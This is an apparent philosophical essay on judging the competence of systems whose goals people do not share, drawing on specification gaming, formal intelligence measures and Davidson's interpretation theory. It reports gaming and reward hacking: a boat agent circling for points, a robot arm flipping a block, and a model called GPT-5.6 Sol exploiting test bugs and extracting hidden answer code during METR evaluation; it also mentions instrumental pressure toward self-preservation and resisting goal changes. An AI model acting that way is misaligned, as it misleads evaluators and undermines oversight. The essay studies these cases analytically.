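# Whether People Can Judge Intelligence and Competence Outside Human Values

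## What goes into a judgement of competence

To judge a person, animal or machine competent is to judge that it can do something well. People usually set the standard for "well" by what they want, so a surgeon, a sheepdog and a chess program each count as good at what somebody wants from them. Judgements of intelligence work in much the same way, over a wider range of tasks. This standard is harder to take for granted with AI systems, because a system may pursue something that nobody wants, that nobody has noticed, or perhaps that people have no words for. Philosophers and AI evaluators disagree about whether people can still judge such a system fairly.

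*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that the AI company OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to repeat those that bring reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal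 way.

The agent failed by its designers' standard but beat people by the game's own count. Nobody disputes what the boat did, but the verdicts differ because a judgement of competence has five parts that people can fill in differently: the behaviour they look at, the level of description at which they record it, the goal they hold it to, the measure that stands in for the goal, and the comparison class, meaning the others against whom they rank the system. Human values can enter at every one of these, provided "values" is taken broadly to include the goals people care about, the standards of success they apply and the distinctions they find worth drawing.

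### Where values enter

Even a record of behaviour involves a judgement, because someone has to decide what goes into it. For the same run, a judge who sees only the final score may well reach a different verdict from one who sees only a video of a burning boat. With current systems, it is also not obvious whose behaviour the record shows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model (one that acts as well as writes) as a language model plus a harness, the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. The same model may behave differently in another harness, so anyone who says "the model failed" has already judged that the harness was not at fault.

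A judgement of competence also depends on the level of description, which is easier to overlook. OpenAI trained its boat agent with *Universe* (2016), a platform that showed agents the pixels of a screen and received keyboard and mouse commands. A description at that level contains only coloured dots and key presses, with no boat or lagoon. In a coarser description, a boat is going round in circles. If the description also includes the targets and their timing, the circling starts to look like skill. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, hold that whether a thing counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features someone has chosen to track.

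People tend to choose levels at which the differences they care about show up, but an image classifier has no reason to. In *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, Holm and Banerjee (2024) point out that a classifier trained from scratch on photographs of animals may pick up on the pasture and ignore the cow, since the background colour is the simpler feature. That is a stupid mistake if one wanted the classifier to recognise cows, but it is hard to say what the mistake was without reference to that goal.

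A robot arm shows the difference between the goal and the measure better than the boat does. In a case retold by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming*, the goal was for the arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The measure was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm simply flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues say such behaviour is a good sign to someone developing learning algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it was set, but a problem to someone who wants stacked blocks. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block towards one end and Move 37 towards the other. Move 37 was the program AlphaGo's move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised experts and proved pivotal. They say they have no objective way to distinguish between the two sorts of solution.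 This may be too pessimistic about the Lego case, where everyone involved can say which outcome they had in mind, but they are right that the arm's movements alone do not settle which sort of solution it found.

The ambiguity in the boat race arose again ten years later, when the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon therefore depends on how evaluators treat these attempts.

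| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Estimates from a single set of test runs differ by a factor of more than twenty, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

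People also change their measures after a machine has met them. Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, recalls that chess served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less to discussions of intelligence. Wounded pride may explain some of this change, but surely people also found that the test captured less than they had hoped. Béchard also cites OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". That definition openly makes economic value part of the measure.

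A judgement of competence also depends on whom the system is compared with. The boat agent outscored "human players", but that description doesn't specify which players or how much they had practised. On the same platform, an agent trained for an hour scored +17 at the video game Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21. People playing the same version reached only −11, which OpenAI attributed to the game running at four times its normal speed. Their low score probably reflects their reflexes more than their understanding of Pong.

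Slower tasks have the same difficulty. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on the visual puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, warns that its average scores come from online workers paid at a particular rate, and might change with other incentives, tighter time limits or a broader sample. Critics of machines can err in the other direction. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes the mistake of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated conception of human competence, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation".

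### From performance to a fair verdict

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion under given conditions, from competence, which is its underlying capacity. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives everyday examples of the difference. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, yet when psychologists show them puppet shows, which require no control of the hands, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface.

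Better testing can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, but he never acquired its syntax. Firestone calls such allowances "species-fair" and asks researchers to make them when comparing people with machines.

Performance and competence both still depend on a standard of success. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour fits some normative standard, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. *Just aware enough* (2026) takes up Harding and Sharadin's definition, which brings in a goal by saying that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". As far as anyone can tell,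 the boat agent never tried to finish the race, so its circling is weak evidence that it could not finish and no evidence that it could. GPT-5.6 Sol raises the same problem, since a model that extracts the answer has not shown whether it could have worked the answer out. When METR discarded such attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the table is so wide.

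People can make two opposite errors when they infer competence from performance. Anthropomorphism is crediting a system with human traits without enough evidence. For example, a viewer might see contempt for the rules in a boat that has only learned which movements earn points. Anthropocentric bias is missing or dismissing a capacity because it does not appear in the human way. A viewer with this bias might notice the flames and the wrong-way driving and conclude that the agent is just bad at the game.

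A fair judgement, as defined here, is a verdict on competence that does not change with the judge's approval of the goal or familiarity with the method. A fair judge may think the goal worthless or vile, as long as someone who admired it would have to reach the same verdict on the same evidence. A fair verdict can still be wrong. For the boat, a fair verdict might be that it is better than human players at collecting points, by the game's count, and untested at finishing a race.

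People find it hard to keep their approval of someone out of their judgement of that person's competence, and they do not seem to notice its influence. *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2018) reports a pilot study in which 82 per cent of 98 participants said, in every scenario they saw, that facts such as shoplifting or cheating on a spouse were irrelevant to whether a man was competent at his job. Yet in six further studies, with 1,567 participants in all, people rated wrongdoers as less competent, whether the wrong was an imagined transgression, cheating on a laboratory task or selfishness in an economic game.

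The researchers favour the explanation that participants read immoral conduct as a sign of low social intelligence, which seemed to be the case because the effect disappeared when the wrongdoer was presented as socially very intelligent. If bad conduct is evidence of a missing skill, marking someone down for it may be a fair inference. But it seems a doubtful inference to make about an engineer, and there is no obvious reason to extend it to a machine. The studies also varied people's conduct, which is not quite the same as varying the goal of a task.

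### Goals that people do not share, do not know or cannot express

How much a judge can assess also depends on how well the judge understands the goal. An unshared goal is one the judge can state but does not value. Scoring points was an unshared goal for OpenAI's researchers once they had worked out why the boat was circling. If the judge could state the goal but has not identified it, the goal is unknown. A passer-by who has never heard of the targets sees a boat going in circles, and a sentence of explanation would be enough to tell them the goal.

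An inexpressible goal depends on distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which makes examples hard to give. Perhaps the closest is a kind of image Firestone describes, which looks like visual noise to people but which a classifier labels "armadillo" or "crossword puzzle". A system might aim to produce images with whatever property the classifier is responding to. People could count its successes by running the classifier, but they would be relying on the classifier's output instead of judging for themselves. The example is imperfect because researchers might some day describe the property in terms people can grasp, which would show that the goal had only been unknown, not inexpressible. Whether any real system has goals that people could never express is an open question.

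People who can judge a goal they dislike may not be able to judge every goal. To score the boat, a judge has to know that points come from targets, count the points, and compare the count with that of other players. None of this requires liking points, so a judge can set the dislike aside.

A judge who lacks the concept needed to state the goal cannot carry out these steps. Such a judge cannot check whether a proposed measure fits the goal, and does not know at which level of description success and failure would differ, or which other systems were attempting the same thing. Good will does not help. More observation might well clear up an unknown goal, but it does not help here as long as the judge keeps recording in the old terms, because a masterly run and a botched one could both look like noise. The judge could use an instrument, or another AI system, that does draw the distinction, but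 would then need some reason to trust it other than their own observation. So showing that people can fairly judge competence at goals they do not share would not settle whether they can do so for goals they cannot express.

There are four competing views on how far people can judge competence fairly. The first is that people can judge it against any goal, because how well a system attains a goal is a matter of fact, whatever anyone thinks of the goal. This fits Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, quoted by Holm and Banerjee, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The second view is that recognising a mind requires shared standards. If behaviour made no sense at all by an interpreter's own standards, that interpreter could not count it as pursuing a goal, let alone pursuing one competently. The third view is that every measure of intelligence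 depends on a frame that someone has chosen in advance, and that a ranking of systems holds only within that frame. The frame includes a level of description, a set of tasks, their weights, and a reference machine, which is the computer used to define how simple a task is. The fourth view, defended by Millière and Rathkopf, is that human-centred bias can be corrected if researchers start from human abilities and then move away from them through experiments and the study of a system's inner workings.

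## The view that competence can be judged against any goal

People can recognise skill in someone whose aims they condemn. A locksmith can tell whether a burglar picked a lock neatly, and a detective may rate one forger well above another. Those who think people can judge competence against any goal model their view on such judgments. On this view, a goal is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, and a system does well to the extent that it achieves outcomes high in the ranking.

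This view would fail if any sufficiently intelligent system had to have particular goals. Anyone who found a system pursuing something pointless or wicked would then have good reason to rate its intelligence lower. The view also needs a measure of success that works for goals as different as winning a race and counting grains of sand. Without one, a judge could know exactly what a system's goal was and still be unable to tell how impressive its results were.

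### Why intelligence does not fix the goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, an AI system might care only about the number of grains of sand on the island of Boracay and be extremely good at finding ways to count them.

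By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. To show how narrow this definition is, he uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way unless they fall on a future Tuesday. The man would always choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan very well, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays, and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if every fully rational agent would grasp moral truths and act on them, a system might be excellent at prediction and planning but lack something else that full rationality requires.

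The thesis therefore owes some of its plausibility to the definition. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes seeing which goals are worth having will not accept Bostrom's use of the word. But I doubt this matters much

 for judging competence, because getting what one aims at is a capacity people can assess by itself, whatever they call it. Bostrom's own reason for choosing the thin definition is that it bears most directly on what a system will do.

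Bostrom cautions that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and says that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took it twenty years to look up. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with any of the remaining goals. For agents that people could actually build, he claims only that high intelligence constrains their goals extremely little.

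Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal it receives, and any measurable goal can supply such a signal. No computer can run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines an agent with its powers trying to design a more modest agent that could exist in the physical world and would serve some goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis for G has to say that this attempt would fail, and that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive would also fail to design an efficient agent with that goal.

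Armstrong's argument from oracles starts with a system, the oracle, that accurately predicts the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects it to an agent of ordinary human ability with goal G. The agent asks what each available action would lead to, then takes the one that best serves G. Together they make a highly intelligent system with goal G. To reject this conclusion, an opponent would have to hold that accurate predictions stop being available when somebody wants to use them for the wrong purpose. That is hard to believe, since a weather forecast can help a smuggler as well as a rescue party.

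These arguments show less about goals that people cannot express. Armstrong thinks his methods could almost certainly produce a human-level AI with any "human-comprehensible goal", and his imagined society of designers would presumably need to understand G before working towards it. The argument from AIXI covers more goals, but only those that something can measure.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of success across goals

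Even if a system can be brilliant at counting sand, a judge still needs to know how brilliant. Shane Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. It can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each action. A program qualifies, and so does a person pushing buttons.
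- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a reference machine, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change how agents rank.
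- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

The weights reward agents for expecting simple patterns. An intelligence test counts 10 as the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They also want a single lucky result to count for little. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note, so after twelve rounds any sensible player will keep saying it. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round, so a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. The sensible player still does better when results are averaged over many environments.

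To show the arithmetic, suppose there are only two environments. Environment A rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down", and environment B is a complicated board game. The shortest program for A is 3 bits long and the shortest for B is 6 bits long (real ones would be much longer). There are also two agents, a specialist that plays the board game perfectly and does little else, and a generalist.

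| | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A (3 bits) | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Environment B (6 bits) | 1/64 ≈ 0.016 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.028 | 0.105 |

The specialist's total is 0.125 × 0.1 + 0.016 × 1.0, and the generalist's is 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.016 × 0.3. The generalist therefore scores almost four times as high, despite being poor at the board game. Legg and Hutter similarly rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because the learner can learn simple patterns almost anywhere and Deep Blue can only play chess.

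An environment's weight depends on the length of its program, not on whether people approve of what it rewards. If environment A rewarded the agent for repeating its last action instead of alternating, its program would be about as long, so its weight would be about the same. For any game in the sum there is a similar one that rewards losing. Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", and it also does not depend on how an agent succeeds. They describe intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, some of which people may not have. The philosopher Ned Block had objected to purely behavioural tests by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how such a machine works, provided it really succeeds across a huge range of problems.

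The weights nonetheless favour competence in simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* objects that performance in environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determines an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) calls this a bias towards agents that do well in simple environments. In the example, even perfect play at the board game adds only 1/64 to the specialist's score. A system with a complex skill would get little credit for it, whether or not anyone liked what the skill was for.

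The formula also cannot be used as a test, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results.

A more serious difficulty in judging systems with strange goals is that the formula's goals come from the environments, not from the agent. A sand-counter that ignored every reward signal would score very badly, however well it counted. Legg and Hutter admit that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. Their formula measures how well an agent serves the goals it is given. Judging how well it serves its own goal requires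 a measure based on the agent's ranking of outcomes.

### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a measure of this kind. The judge needs the agent's ranking of outcomes and some way of saying how large each part of the space of outcomes is, which may just mean counting them. The judge then works out what share of all possible outcomes the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved:

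optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes ranked at least as high)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent brings about the one it ranks fourth. Four outcomes, or 1/256 of the total, are at least that good. Since 256 is 2 to the power of 8, the agent scores 8 bits. Someone picking outcomes at random would do as well only once in 256 attempts on average.

If the judge reverses the ranking, the same outcome becomes the fourth worst. Now 1,021 of the 1,024 outcomes are at least as good, and the score falls to about 0.004 bits, even though the agent has done nothing different. The measure is neutral between the two rankings, but a judge has to choose one before calculating a score, and a judge who chooses the wrong one may mistake a highly capable agent for an idle one.

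The boat in CoastRunners would get a high score from a judge who ranked runs by points and a very low one from a judge who ranked them by finishing position, whatever either judge thought of the ranking. Judging fairly against a goal one does not share mostly requires applying the measure in this way, regardless of one's opinion of it. The judge also does not need to be familiar with the method, because the score depends only on the outcome.

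But if an evaluator ignores the method and the goal is only that the tests pass, GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of the hidden answers counts as a full success. To exclude it, the evaluator has to add the prohibition to the goal.

Optimization power also measures performance on only one occasion, so inferring competence from it requires further evidence. A score of 8 bits might come from luck or persistence. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials, and a program that drew 256 outcomes at random and kept the best would typically score about 8 bits with no insight. Another pointed out that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain, and he reserves the word for "efficient cross-domain optimization". A third reader thought that climbing a single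 hill should count for less than finding the highest of many peaks, and Yudkowsky replied that this was a question of effort. Effort depends on who is searching, because a problem that one mind solves easily may be too hard for another.

To judge a system's competence, a person has to look at repeated attempts, varied tasks and the resources the system used. This is also true when the person shares the system's goal, so the need for such evidence is no special reason to distrust judgments about goals the person doesn't share.

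Measuring from chance has an advantage over relying on what people find impressive. Yudkowsky observes that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find them very hard. A machine that falls short of such a solution therefore looks stupid to them, even if it has done far better than chance. He thinks this is one reason people say AI has made no progress. But someone still has to decide what counts as chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution, which might represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. Changing the default can change the number of bits assigned to the same outcome.

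### A machine of unknown purpose

Anything can look competent if a judge who does not know the goal infers it from the outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. A judge who supposes that some mind wanted exactly that string can award the result 30 bits, the highest possible score.

His safeguard is to require that a hypothesis about a goal shorten the description of the observations by more than the length of the hypothesis itself. Specifying the string the mind supposedly wanted takes 30 bits, so the judge has gained nothing. If the same string kept appearing, the hypothesis would start to shorten the overall description by predicting new observations. The judge uses some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to infer how capable the system is, and the rest should fit both inferences. There must also be no simpler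 mechanical explanation. For example, saying that a coin with two heads "wants" to land heads adds nothing.

Armstrong suggests a rougher test, checking whether a system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it makes ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is probably one of its goals. Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the right goal, and Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a theorem that shows limits on what can be inferred from behaviour alone.

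In November 2008, Yudkowsky considered whether a judge could recognise intelligence without even a guess at its goal. In his example, a traveller lands on an alien planet and finds a large object of gleaming metal. Heavy currents run through its cables, which are flexible high-temperature superconductors, and dozens of gears turn in perfect mesh. The traveller has no idea what the object is for, yet seems entitled to conclude that something intelligent made it. Readers returned to this example in a later thread on *Recognizing Intelligence*.

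This seems to be a problem for Yudkowsky's own account, on which intelligence is the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. It is hard to see how anyone could recognise that ability without knowing the target. Yudkowsky rejects the reply that recognising intelligence has nothing to do with targets, because without some standard the traveller would have no reason to identify the metal object, rather than a cloud or a clump of dirt, as a machine.

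The traveller finds evidence of competence in the machine's parts. Metal is hard and keeps its shape for a long time, so it suits a machine that has to keep working. Gears carry mechanical force from one place to another. Most randomly chosen shapes would jam or fly apart if they turned against each other, so meshing gears are among the few that work, even if nobody knows what the force is for. Keeping a shape and carrying a force are instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve other goals. They help with so many that the traveller can recognise a good solution without knowing which ones the makers had in mind.

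Yudkowsky assumes that the makers' goals have some regularity over time. If their goals changed at random from one moment to the next, they would have no use for anything durable. They could not achieve such goals, and no observer could detect it if they did. He grants that carrying force is not a problem every possible mind would face, and he denies that the traveller starts with no hypothesis. Someone who saw aliens making cheesecakes in many different times and places would conclude that they liked cheesecake rather than call it a coincidence, because the observer already expects to find order in alien minds.

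Bostrom offers a similar idea about the behaviour of AI systems. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent with plans for the future usually has reason to stay in existence and to stop others from altering its final goals. A judge could look for skill at pursuing these intermediate goals without knowing the final goal. Failure would be harder to interpret, since an agent that makes no effort to survive might not be intelligent enough to see why survival would help, or might have a final goal that does not require it.

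Several of Yudkowsky's original readers thought that the traveller was assuming a purpose without saying so. One of them pointed out that a bomb is a machine meant to fly apart. If the aliens had built their gears to fly apart, then gears that stayed together would be badly made, so anyone who praises the meshing has already guessed what the gears are for. The objection is correct, but Yudkowsky can accept most of it. He does guess at an intermediate purpose, and reasonably, because very few arrangements of metal would carry force so smoothly. Even a bomb has parts that must hold together until it goes off. But the objection does rule out judging the whole machine this way.

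The same reader warned that Yudkowsky was close to restating the watchmaker argument, the theologian William Paley's case that living things are so intricate that they must have had a designer. The reply in the discussion was that Paley was right about how well organisms fit their functions but wrong to conclude that God was responsible. Intelligent aliens are a much more modest hypothesis than God, since the universe is already known to have produced intelligence.

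This answers the charge about God but not the one about intelligence. Another reader noted that evolution, which has no intelligence, has also produced gears and electrical conductors. The traveller can recognise that some process has selected these parts for what they do, but that process might be evolution or instinct. In the later thread, a reader imagined alien "bees" that assembled such machines as instinctively as real bees build hives, and expected their machines to be rather alike. If so, the traveller could look for variety, because makers who solved many different problems with many different machines would look more like the general problem-solvers that score well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

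The traveller also has to know what happens without a maker. One reader gave the example of a grain of salt shaped like a perfect dodecahedron. The shape is very simple, but salt naturally forms cubes, so someone probably cut it. A visitor who knew nothing about salt would see only a pretty crystal. The traveller's expectations about the makers matter too. In the discussion of optimization power, a reader observed that if any mind would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that no mind was involved, even though chance would do that well only about once in a thousand tries.

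A judge who does not know what a piece of work is for can still assess parts of it fairly. The traveller can say that the gears carry force well, and that verdict would hold whether the makers were running a hospital or a death camp. But the machine as a whole could still be a failure, because its makers may have wanted it to stop a year ago.

More observation might reveal the purpose, as long as the traveller can notice when the aliens do the same thing twice. In the cheesecake example, the traveller can notice this because people already have the concept of a cheesecake. If the aliens' goal were inexpressible, the traveller might see no repetition.

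## The view that recognising a mind requires shared standards

The traveller who found the alien machine could wait for its makers and ask them what it is for. To understand the answer, the traveller would have to learn their language without a dictionary or anyone who spoke both languages. The American philosopher Donald Davidson called this task radical interpretation. He argued that an interpreter can succeed only by finding the speakers right about most things. Otherwise, the interpreter would have no grounds for thinking that they were speaking, or had thoughts at all.

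If Davidson is right, nobody could identify a mind and then discover that it disagreed with people about nearly everything. This would be a problem for the view that people can judge competence against any goal, because people might not recognise that the systems with the strangest goals have goals.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson set out the problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that his interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. An interpreter can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. For example, a visitor might notice that people call out the same words whenever it starts to rain.

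Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives an everyday example of the resulting difficulty. Two friends see a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. The speaker may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use "yawl" for boats that other people call ketches. If the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks the unusual use of the word is more likely.

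The listener can decide this because the friends share the rest of their language. Someone interpreting an unknown language faces the same choice with every sentence. Davidson's full argument, drawn from several papers, runs as follows:

1. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends both on what the sentence means and on what the speaker believes. The interpreter observes only the combined result.
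2. The interpreter cannot find out the speaker's beliefs in any detail without understanding the speaker's words, and cannot understand the words without knowing a good deal about the beliefs. Meaning and belief therefore have to be worked out together.
3. The only way to start is to assume that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own lights. If people hold a sentence true when it rains and not otherwise, the interpreter takes it to mean that it is raining. Davidson calls this policy charity.
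4. Every successful interpretation therefore gives the speaker a large number of beliefs that the interpreter shares. Disagreements make sense only against that background.
5. A creature needs language to have beliefs.
6. So if an interpreter could find no broad agreement with a creature, the interpreter would have no evidence that it had a mind. Nobody could be in a position to judge that another mind's beliefs or concepts were radically different from their own.

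An interpreter needs charity, in this sense, as much to decode an enemy's radio messages as to talk to a friend, so it has nothing to do with kindness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into the assumption that the speaker is largely consistent (the principle of coherence) and the assumption that the speaker is largely right about their surroundings (the principle of correspondence).

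The claim that belief needs language comes from a later paper, Davidson's *Rational Animals*. It discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson supposes that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could be asked, but the dog's barking fits either description, and Davidson doubts that the dog has beliefs as definite as those people attribute to it.

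*Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011) sets out Davidson's premises that all attitudes, such as hoping or intending, require a background of beliefs, and that having a belief requires the concept of belief. Davidson then argues that only a creature with language can have that concept, because it has to understand that it could be mistaken. The premise that having a belief requires the concept of belief is probably the weakest part of the argument. A small child seems able to believe that there is a biscuit in the tin well before it can think about beliefs, and being surprised by an empty tin does not obviously require more than that belief.

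Even if Davidson is right about evidence, a lack of evidence for a mind does not show that there is no mind. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads him as claiming only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. On that reading, there might be minds that no person could recognise. A judge who met one would be entitled to say that they cannot tell whether it has a mind, but not that it has none.

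Davidson also argues more directly against the idea of a language that nobody could translate into a familiar one. Such a language would have to be, in his words, "largely true but not translatable". But people explain what makes a sentence true with statements such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", and for a foreign sentence, the second half of the statement has to be a translation. Davidson concludes that people do not understand truth in a language independently of translation, and so have no clear idea of what an untranslatable language would be.

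Davidson considers whether an intermediary could give people access to a language they cannot translate themselves. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but no English speaker can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how anyone would know that the Saturnians were translating. If a Saturnian said so, English speakers would have to wonder whether they had understood him correctly. The same doubt would arise about an AI system that claimed to understand another system's goals but could not explain them to people.

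This seems hasty. If English speakers had dealt with Saturnians for years and found their reports accurate on thousands of subjects, they would have good reason to believe a Saturnian who said that the Plutonians were talking, even though they would not know what the Plutonians were talking about.

### How far charity extends to values

In the 1974 paper, Davidson mainly discusses beliefs, though he remarks that a fuller theory would also consider attitudes such as wishing a sentence true. In her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the philosopher Marcia Cavell summarises several essays in which he later developed this idea, arguing that an interpreter has to work out beliefs, meanings and desires together. On her account, he treats desire as the most basic of the three and holds that understanding another person presumes shared evaluations as well as shared beliefs. The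 interpreter cannot avoid fitting the other person's attitudes, to some degree, to the interpreter's own values.

Davidson's principle of charity covers values as well as beliefs and logic. In his view, people can disagree about some values, but only if they share enough others for each to identify what the other values.

It is less clear how much agreement this requires. Bostrom's sand-counting AI system has a final goal that nobody shares, but it would want calm weather, sharp cameras and a reliable power supply, and it would prefer an accurate count to a wrong one. An interpreter could explain almost everything it did through wants that people also have. If these instrumental wants count as shared values, the sand-counter easily meets Davidson's requirement, and his argument is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

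Davidson might instead require agreement about what is worth having for its own sake. In that case, no one could interpret the sand-counter. That is hard to accept, because an observer who watched it measure beaches all day could surely make a reasonable guess about what it was doing.

The philosopher Richard Grandy, in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), proposed a weaker requirement that he called the principle of humanity. An interpreter should suppose that a speaker's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world in much the way the interpreter's own are. The interpreter can still attribute false beliefs to the speaker if most people would have formed them in the same position. For example, someone who has never left a wide plain may well think the earth is flat. Davidson also allows for errors that an interpreter can explain, so he and Grandy differ less than they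 might seem to.

Grandy's principle of humanity also makes strange goals easier to attribute. An interpreter who knows that the CoastRunners agent received points for hitting targets can see why it would pursue them, without thinking they are worth anything. But the principle is harder to apply to machines than to people, because the interpreter has to imagine what anyone would believe or want in the system's position, and few people have much idea what it would be like to learn about the world from labelled photographs alone. Humanity requires less agreement than charity does, but it depends more on the interpreter's psychology resembling the system's.

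### Wittgenstein's lion and Nagel's nine-year-olds

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he described a traveller in a country with wholly unfamiliar traditions, who may master the language and still not understand the people. Readers often take him to mean that understanding others depends on sharing enough of their way of life.

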